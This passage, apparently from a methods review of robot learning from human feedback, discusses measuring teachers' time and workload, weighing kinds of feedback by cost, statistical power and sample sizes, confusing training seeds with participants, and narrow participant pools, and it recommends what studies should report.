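| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | No |

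Comparisons clearly removed the physical work. It is unclear whether they also reduced the mental work, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected with groups of 12 people.

Workload is also different from boredom. Lyu and colleagues measured mental load with a single question and found no significant difference between their interfaces. But people rated labelling less boring with the new interface (4.19 versus 4.95 out of 7), even though it took longer. In their pilot study, one participant called labelling just 36 pairs "incredibly tedious".

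Boredom matters because someone teaching a robot at home can stop. *How Should We Teach Robots?* asks people whether they would use each method again. A more direct test would let people stop whenever they liked, and record how many questions they had answered and how well the robot had learned by then.

### Putting a price on each kind of feedback

Query counts are least meaningful when a robot learns from several kinds of feedback. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022), people could guide an arm through a whole task, push it during part of a movement, or rank movements they had watched. The software compares what the person did with slightly altered versions and learns to give the original a higher reward, so one demonstration can supply many comparisons. In the user study, people preferred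 this approach to the alternatives, and the robot's movements matched the intended task better. The total number of demonstrations, pushes and rankings would be a poor measure of how much work the teaching took.

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, try to weigh the kinds of feedback against one another. Before each query, the software estimates the information gain from a demonstration, a correction, a comparison and a yes-or-no judgement. It then picks the one with the highest value of

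information gain / log(cost)

In one example, the effort scores for INQUIRE were 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no judgement. When all kinds of feedback had the same score, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then mostly for comparisons. With the unequal scores, it asked for more yes-or-no judgements. On average across the tasks, INQUIRE learned more for a given amount of effort than methods that used one kind of feedback or a fixed sequence.

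The logarithm understates the effort of more demanding feedback. A demonstration takes four times as much effort as a yes-or-no judgement, but it needs only 1.86 times the information to rank higher. The result also depends on the unit of effort. If effort were measured in minutes and a researcher converted it to seconds, a demonstration would need only 1.24 times the information. Dividing by the effort itself would avoid this problem.

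The costs also didn't come from people, and Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE only with an oracle, which always demonstrated the best available movement. The software used the same β for every kind of feedback. Real people can be much less reliable at demonstrating than at comparing, as Ghosal and colleagues found with slippery controls. Timing a few people as they give each kind of feedback, and measuring their error rates, would give INQUIRE more realistic numbers.

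### Two objections to measuring effort

Both the time people spend teaching and the number of queries a method needs with people depend on the interface. Lyu's two interfaces changed how long people took and how consistent their answers were, and a robot needs more answers when they are less consistent. The effect of the interface is therefore not a reason to count queries instead of measuring time. Researchers can make comparisons fair by using the same interface for every method, and can describe it so that others can judge whether the times apply to their own.

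The other objection is that self-reports are noisy, since one person's 3 may be another's 5. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2* (2025) normalizes each person's NASA-TLX answers by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the spread of their scores. This removes differences between harsh and generous raters, but it also hides whether the teaching was tiring overall, so researchers should publish the original scores as well. Normalizing doesn't remove real differences in people's preferences. In that study, six people preferred to teach the whole task at once, eight preferred to teach it in steps, and two liked both.

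Self-reports and timings have different weaknesses, so each is a useful check on the other. Self-reports alone would have exaggerated the time saved per answer in Yang's study. Lyu's interface would have looked like a change for the worse if it had been judged only by timings.

### A minimal report of effort

A study with human teachers could report effort in a few lines:

- the number of queries people saw, including those they skipped, and any failed demonstrations
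- the median time per query and its spread, including the time spent watching clips
- the total time per person, with instructions and waiting listed separately
- the length of the clips and a short description of the interface
- workload scores, with the exact scales, and whether people would use the method again
- performance plotted against minutes of human time as well as against queries

Most of this requires only a log of when each question appeared and when the person answered it. The questionnaire adds a few minutes per participant.

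Researchers who use only a simulated teacher can't measure these things, but they can multiply their query counts by published times per query for similar clips and kinds of feedback, then check whether the ranking of methods holds across the plausible range of times. In the invented example, the corrections would take less time overall if each took under 39 seconds instead of 45. With a margin that small, researchers would have to time real people to find out which method is quicker to teach.

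## How many participants a robot teaching study needs

A researcher whose new method beats a baseline with a simulated teacher might recruit ten people to check the result. If the two methods then score about the same, either the simulated test was wrong or ten people were too few to show a real difference. A human study can correct a simulated one only if it has enough participants to detect the difference.

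### The arithmetic

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Most researchers aim for 80%. They count a difference as detected, or statistically significant, if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

Researchers often express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely people's scores spread. If one method scores 8 points more than another on average and the standard deviation is 16, d is 0.5, which by convention is a medium effect. When each person tries only one of the two methods,

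people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.5, the formula gives 63 people per group, and an exact calculation gives 64 per group, or 128 in all.

If everyone tries both methods, the researcher can subtract each person's score on one method from their score on the other. A careful teacher probably gets good results with both, and the subtraction removes that advantage. The factor of 2 drops out of the formula, and d becomes the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

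| Effect size (d) | One method each: people per group | Both methods each: people in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 394 | 199 |
| 0.25 | 253 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 17 | 10 |

The two columns describe the same difference in points only if people's scores with the two methods have a correlation of 0.5. To detect the 8-point difference, a study in which each person tries both methods needs about 15 people if the correlation is 0.8 and about 65 if it is 0.

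Halving the difference between two methods roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Ranking methods that score within a few points of each other in simulation may therefore require more than a hundred human teachers. A study in which ten people each try both methods can reliably detect only effects of about d = 1.0 or larger. At d = 1.0, roughly 84% of people do better with the better method.

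### No significant difference

If ten people try both methods and the real effect is d = 0.5, the chance of finding a significant difference is only 29%, so a non-significant result is likely even though one method is better. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, extends about 0.72 standard deviations on either side of the observed average difference. If the differences have a standard deviation of 16 points and average zero in the study, either method could still be about 11 points better.

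To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher has to choose the smallest difference that matters and rule it out. Ruling out a medium effect in either direction takes about 36 people who try both methods, slightly more than it takes to detect such an effect.

*How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) compares three ways of demonstrating a task to a robot: moving the arm by hand, using VR controllers, and using a desktop controller called a SpaceMouse. Among 12 university students, results for the two controller types did not differ significantly, so the paper merged them into one category. This may be sensible because both control the robot from a distance, but a study of 12 people can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.9 or larger.

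An apparent win can be just as uncertain. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a new labelling interface produced better policies than ordinary comparisons in seven of ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, ten sessions would still split at least that unevenly 34% of the time. If the new interface's true win rate is 70%, a study would need about 50 sessions to show the advantage reliably.

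Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. When ten people try both methods, a difference is significant only if the observed d is at least 0.72. If the true value is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates it by at least 43%. If researchers publish only significant results, the published estimates will be too large, and anyone who uses them to plan a new study will recruit too few people.

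In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) give the example of a study with separate groups that needs 64 people per group but recruits 30, which lowers its power to about 47.5%. If the study still finds a significant advantage, they advise the researchers to say that the true effect may be smaller and that larger studies should estimate it.

### Sample sizes and replications

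In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann and colleagues (2022) examined nine meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, to find out whether human–robot interaction research has the problems that made many psychology findings hard to replicate. Several of the meta-analyses gave sample sizes.

| Topic | Average number of people | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Personal space around robots | 48.1 | 37 |
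| Children's trust in robots | 46.5 | 29 |
| Robot design features at work | 27.7 | 22 |
| Unease at humanlike robots | Not given | 21 |

In a fifth meta-analysis, on robot-assisted cognitive training, about three quarters of the studies had fewer than 20 people. The meta-analyses mostly found small to moderate effects. A study that divides 29 people between two conditions would detect a medium effect only about one time in four.

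Psychology has moved towards larger samples. *Increasing Sample Sizes in Psychology over Time* covered 3,176 studies in six journals and found that the median sample size rose from 40 people in 1995 to 122.5 in 2019.

Some studies of human–robot interaction made the problem worse by leaving out averages, measures of spread or effect sizes, so the meta-analyses had to exclude them. Leichtmann and colleagues also found poorly defined concepts, unvalidated questionnaires, and signs that researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number. A robot teaching study could easily run five tests, one each for performance, workload, trust, ease of use and preference. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive.

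The early replications were discouraging but few. In one, Ullman and colleagues repeated their own 42-person study of trust in robots with new samples of 140, 200 and 396 people. They failed to reproduce most of the results and concluded that their main finding had been a false positive. A VR version of another study also failed to reproduce the original result, but with only 38 people it could easily have missed a real effect. Laboratories in Germany, the United States and Mexico had more success reproducing an effect already known from psychology, using samples of 47, 51 and 72. They couldn't compare their results on people's perceptions of the robot because two sites lost data.

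Leichtmann and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few replications to estimate reliably how often findings hold. Their evidence also comes mostly from studies of trust, comfort and other opinions. The effects of a teaching method on what a robot learns may be larger, so a small teaching study is not necessarily underpowered.

More recent replications haven't settled the question for robot teaching. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (Laban, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) repeated the team's own earlier work on what people disclose to a social robot. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors* (Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues, 2025) found that replications made up about 9% of 550 studies in the main journal of human factors, the wider field that studies how people use machines. Doane and colleagues note that this is more than in some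 related fields, but that more independent replications might be valuable.

### How rarely researchers plan for power

Bartlett and colleagues looked for power analyses in 68 papers with human experiments from two robotics conferences, held in 2019 and 2020. Only five reported one. Three of these calculated a sample size in advance, and one of the three needed close to 250 people but tested 49. The other two papers calculated power only after the study, too late to change the number of participants.

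Bartlett and colleagues accept that some studies will fall short of 80% power. A smaller study may be the only option when participants are hard to recruit, and it can prepare for a larger one. They ask researchers to report the power and word their conclusions accordingly. They also warn that a very large online sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant, so researchers should report the effect size as well.

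Surveys of robot learning papers suggest similar habits. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* surveyed 45 preference-learning papers. Of those with human participants, only 41% included non-experts, and none described the participants in enough detail. *PhAIL* (2026) examined 13 papers that tested learned policies on real robots. Most ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. These trials tested only the robots. A study in which people teach a real robot has uncertainty from both the robot and the teachers.

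### Training runs are not people

Researchers in this field can easily make the mistake of counting training runs as participants. Training involves random choices determined by a number called the random seed, so researchers usually train several policies with different seeds and average the scores. If all the policies learn from one person's labels, the variation between them shows how much the algorithm's results depend on the seed, but not how the method would work with someone else.

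A mixed-effects model separates the two kinds of variation. Let D(i, s) be the lead of method A over method B when both learn from person i's labels with seed s:

D(i, s) = δ + v(i) + e(i, s)

Here δ is the average lead over all possible teachers, which is what the researcher wants to know. The term v(i) is how far the lead for person i differs from that average, and e(i, s) is the variation from the seeds. If v has standard deviation σ_v and e has standard deviation σ_e, then with P people and S seeds per person

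standard error of δ = √(σ_v² / P + σ_e² / (P × S))

More seeds shrink only the second term. Suppose both standard deviations are 10 points and the researcher can afford 20 training runs per method.

| People | Seeds per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.2 |

A researcher who tests with one teacher and calculates the error from the seeds alone gets 10/√20 = 2.2 points, less than a quarter of the real error. The result will look precise, but another teacher could easily reverse it.

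The model estimates σ_v by comparing variation within people with variation between them. Suppose each person's labels are used to train two seeds, the variance between seeds for the same person is 100, and the variance between people's averages is 150. Seeds alone would give those averages a variance of 100/2 = 50. The remaining 100 comes from differences between people, so σ_v is √100 = 10. With one person there is only one average, so no analysis can estimate σ_v.

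If the robot chooses its questions during training, every run needs fresh answers, and each person may have time to teach only one run per method. The researcher can still estimate δ and its standard error correctly, because each person contributes one difference between the methods, but can't separate v from e. Christiano and colleagues had only one human run per task, which isn't enough to estimate δ and its standard error correctly or to separate v from e.

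Having few participants can affect a comparison between real and simulated teachers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020), which had eleven participants, trained a simulated robot arm to sort objects with early advice from either a person or an artificial trainer. Over 300 episodes, the robots collected an average total reward of 589.6 with human advice and 606.7 with artificial advice, a difference of less than 3%.

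The paper reports no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of trainer (p = 0.398), but its p-values match a test that treats the 300 episodes in each condition as separate observations. Episodes from one learning process depend on one another, and running more of them doesn't increase the number of people in the study. The totals for three of the human trainers ranged from 561 to 630, a spread of 69 points, while the averages for the two kinds of trainer differed by 17. The artificial trainer may well be a good substitute on this task, but the test doesn't establish that.

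Repeated demonstrations can cause the same confusion. For *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration* (2019), nine people gave 21 demonstrations each, 189 in all. If differences between people account for 30% of the variation in quality, those 189 demonstrations estimate average quality only about as precisely as one demonstration from each of 27 people would. The benchmark also compares levels of robotics experience, with only three people at each level.

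In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) plan to have people teach a pair of robot arms over several visits to a test home. Their analysis will use mixed-effects models and account for the number of demonstrations and visits. They don't state how many people will take part.

### Who the teachers are

A large sample gives a precise answer only about the kind of people in it. In *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023) reviewed 827 studies in 749 papers from the main conference on human–robot interaction. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that most participants in psychology studies come from.

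Of the studies that reported a location, about 75% took place in Western countries. Of the 9,977 participants with a known nationality, 79% were from Western countries and 64% were American. Highly educated people took part in 239 studies, while people with little education took part in 21. But only 31% of studies reported a location, 33% gave clear information about education, and 9% reported nationality, so the true proportions could be quite different.

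Studies of robot teaching often recruit from an even narrower group. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) had 17 volunteers from an engineering college, 16 of them men. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) had 15 university students, 13 of them men. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recruited staff internally at two institute sites in Germany and analysed data from 44 people.

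Pandemic restrictions limited *LILA* (2021) to ten students. The paper argues that these students reflect a broader group of users and that its results are compelling because they are statistically significant. Significance is evidence that the result was not due to chance among people like those ten, but it can't show that older people or people who have never used a robot would do the same.

Recruiting engineering students could bias the comparison between people and simulated teachers. These students probably have more accurate beliefs about how a robot moves, and in CHARM, people with more robot experience matched the estimated reward slightly more often. A scripted teacher may therefore resemble students more closely than it resembles the people who will eventually use the robot.

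Authors who serve as teachers are a more extreme case, because they also want the experiment to work. Their labels can't show how often an ordinary user would misunderstand a question, no matter how many authors take part.

### What to report

*What and How Are We Reporting in HRI?* (Cordero, Groechel and Matarić, 2022) reviewed 236 studies from the same conference in 2019–2021. Of these, 139 didn't report how they recruited participants, 118 didn't mention payment and 62 gave no information about gender. At least 138 used convenience samples, which the review defines as people from a university or an online recruitment platform. One person classified all the studies, so the counts may contain errors.

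Cordero and colleagues recommend that papers report:

- how and where the researchers recruited people, and why that suits the study
- who could take part, and the reasons for excluding anyone
- the form and value of payment, along with the location and the total time
- gender, from an optional question that lets people answer in their own words

Researchers should also report how much the teachers in a robot teaching study knew about robots and the method, and include the instructions they received, so that readers can judge how far the instructions let teachers follow their own preferences.

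### Fischer's objection

In *Effect confirmed, patient dead* (2020), Fischer replies to Hoffman and Zhao's primer on experiments, whose example study needs 64 people per condition. She argues that such numbers nearly rule out field studies. Many workplaces don't have 64 employees, a school class has 20 to 30 children, and a care home has a limited number of residents. Laboratories can recruit more people, but the volunteers tend to be interested in technology and know that they are in a safe experiment. She also doubts that a larger sample would make many results hold in other settings, because researchers don't yet understand how much the results depend on the people and the context.

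Fischer is right that a rough answer from the right people may be more useful than a precise one from others. But a realistic setting doesn't make a small field study better at detecting a difference. The study can reveal problems that a laboratory would miss, such as residents who never press the feedback button, and still be unable to rank two similar learning methods.

Some field questions also don't require generalising to a larger population. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2023) lists measuring an entire population as one of six ways to justify a sample size. If a care home wants to know which method suits its own 20 residents, it can test all of them.

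### Getting more from fewer people

Within-person designs partly address Fischer's objection. If 25 people in a workplace each try both methods, the study has about 67% power for a medium effect, compared with roughly 23% if they are split into two groups. But people learn from the first method and may be better, or more tired, when they try the second. Half the participants should therefore start with each method, as in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*.

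A Bayesian analysis estimates how probable each size of difference is, given the data and what the researcher assumed beforehand. This is more informative than knowing only whether the difference is significant, but it doesn't remove the need for data. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) would treat its hypothesis as supported only if the 95% range of likely values for the difference lay entirely above differences too small to matter. Simulations based on the study's estimates met that standard 41% of the time with 25 participants. Researchers who use this approach to check a simulated teacher shouldn't use the simulated result as their starting assumption, because a small human study would then mostly repeat it.

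Laboratories can also pool their data. If four laboratories each tested nine people with both methods, they would have 36 participants in total, enough to detect a medium effect if the sites produced similar results. They would need to use the same tasks, interface and instructions, which is fairly easy with simulated robots because every laboratory can run the same software. A mixed-effects model could include a term for differences between sites.

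Online pilots can help researchers plan a field study. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) used responses to videos to estimate that a study with 22 people would have 95% power to detect whether a robot's gestures and speech made people more willing to help it. The effect was very large in the video study but may be smaller when people meet the robot in person, so a careful researcher would recruit more than 22.

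Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data. It doesn't increase statistical power, but it stops researchers from choosing the most favourable of several results afterwards. *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors* (Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues, 2025) reports that most articles in the main human factors journal between 2020 and 2024 mentioned no open science practices such as preregistration.

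The plan for a robot teaching study should include rules for excluding participants. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared feedback that people volunteered with feedback that the system requested, and excluded four of 48 participants because they gave no feedback. If any of the four were in the group that had to volunteer feedback, their lack of feedback was evidence about how well that approach works.
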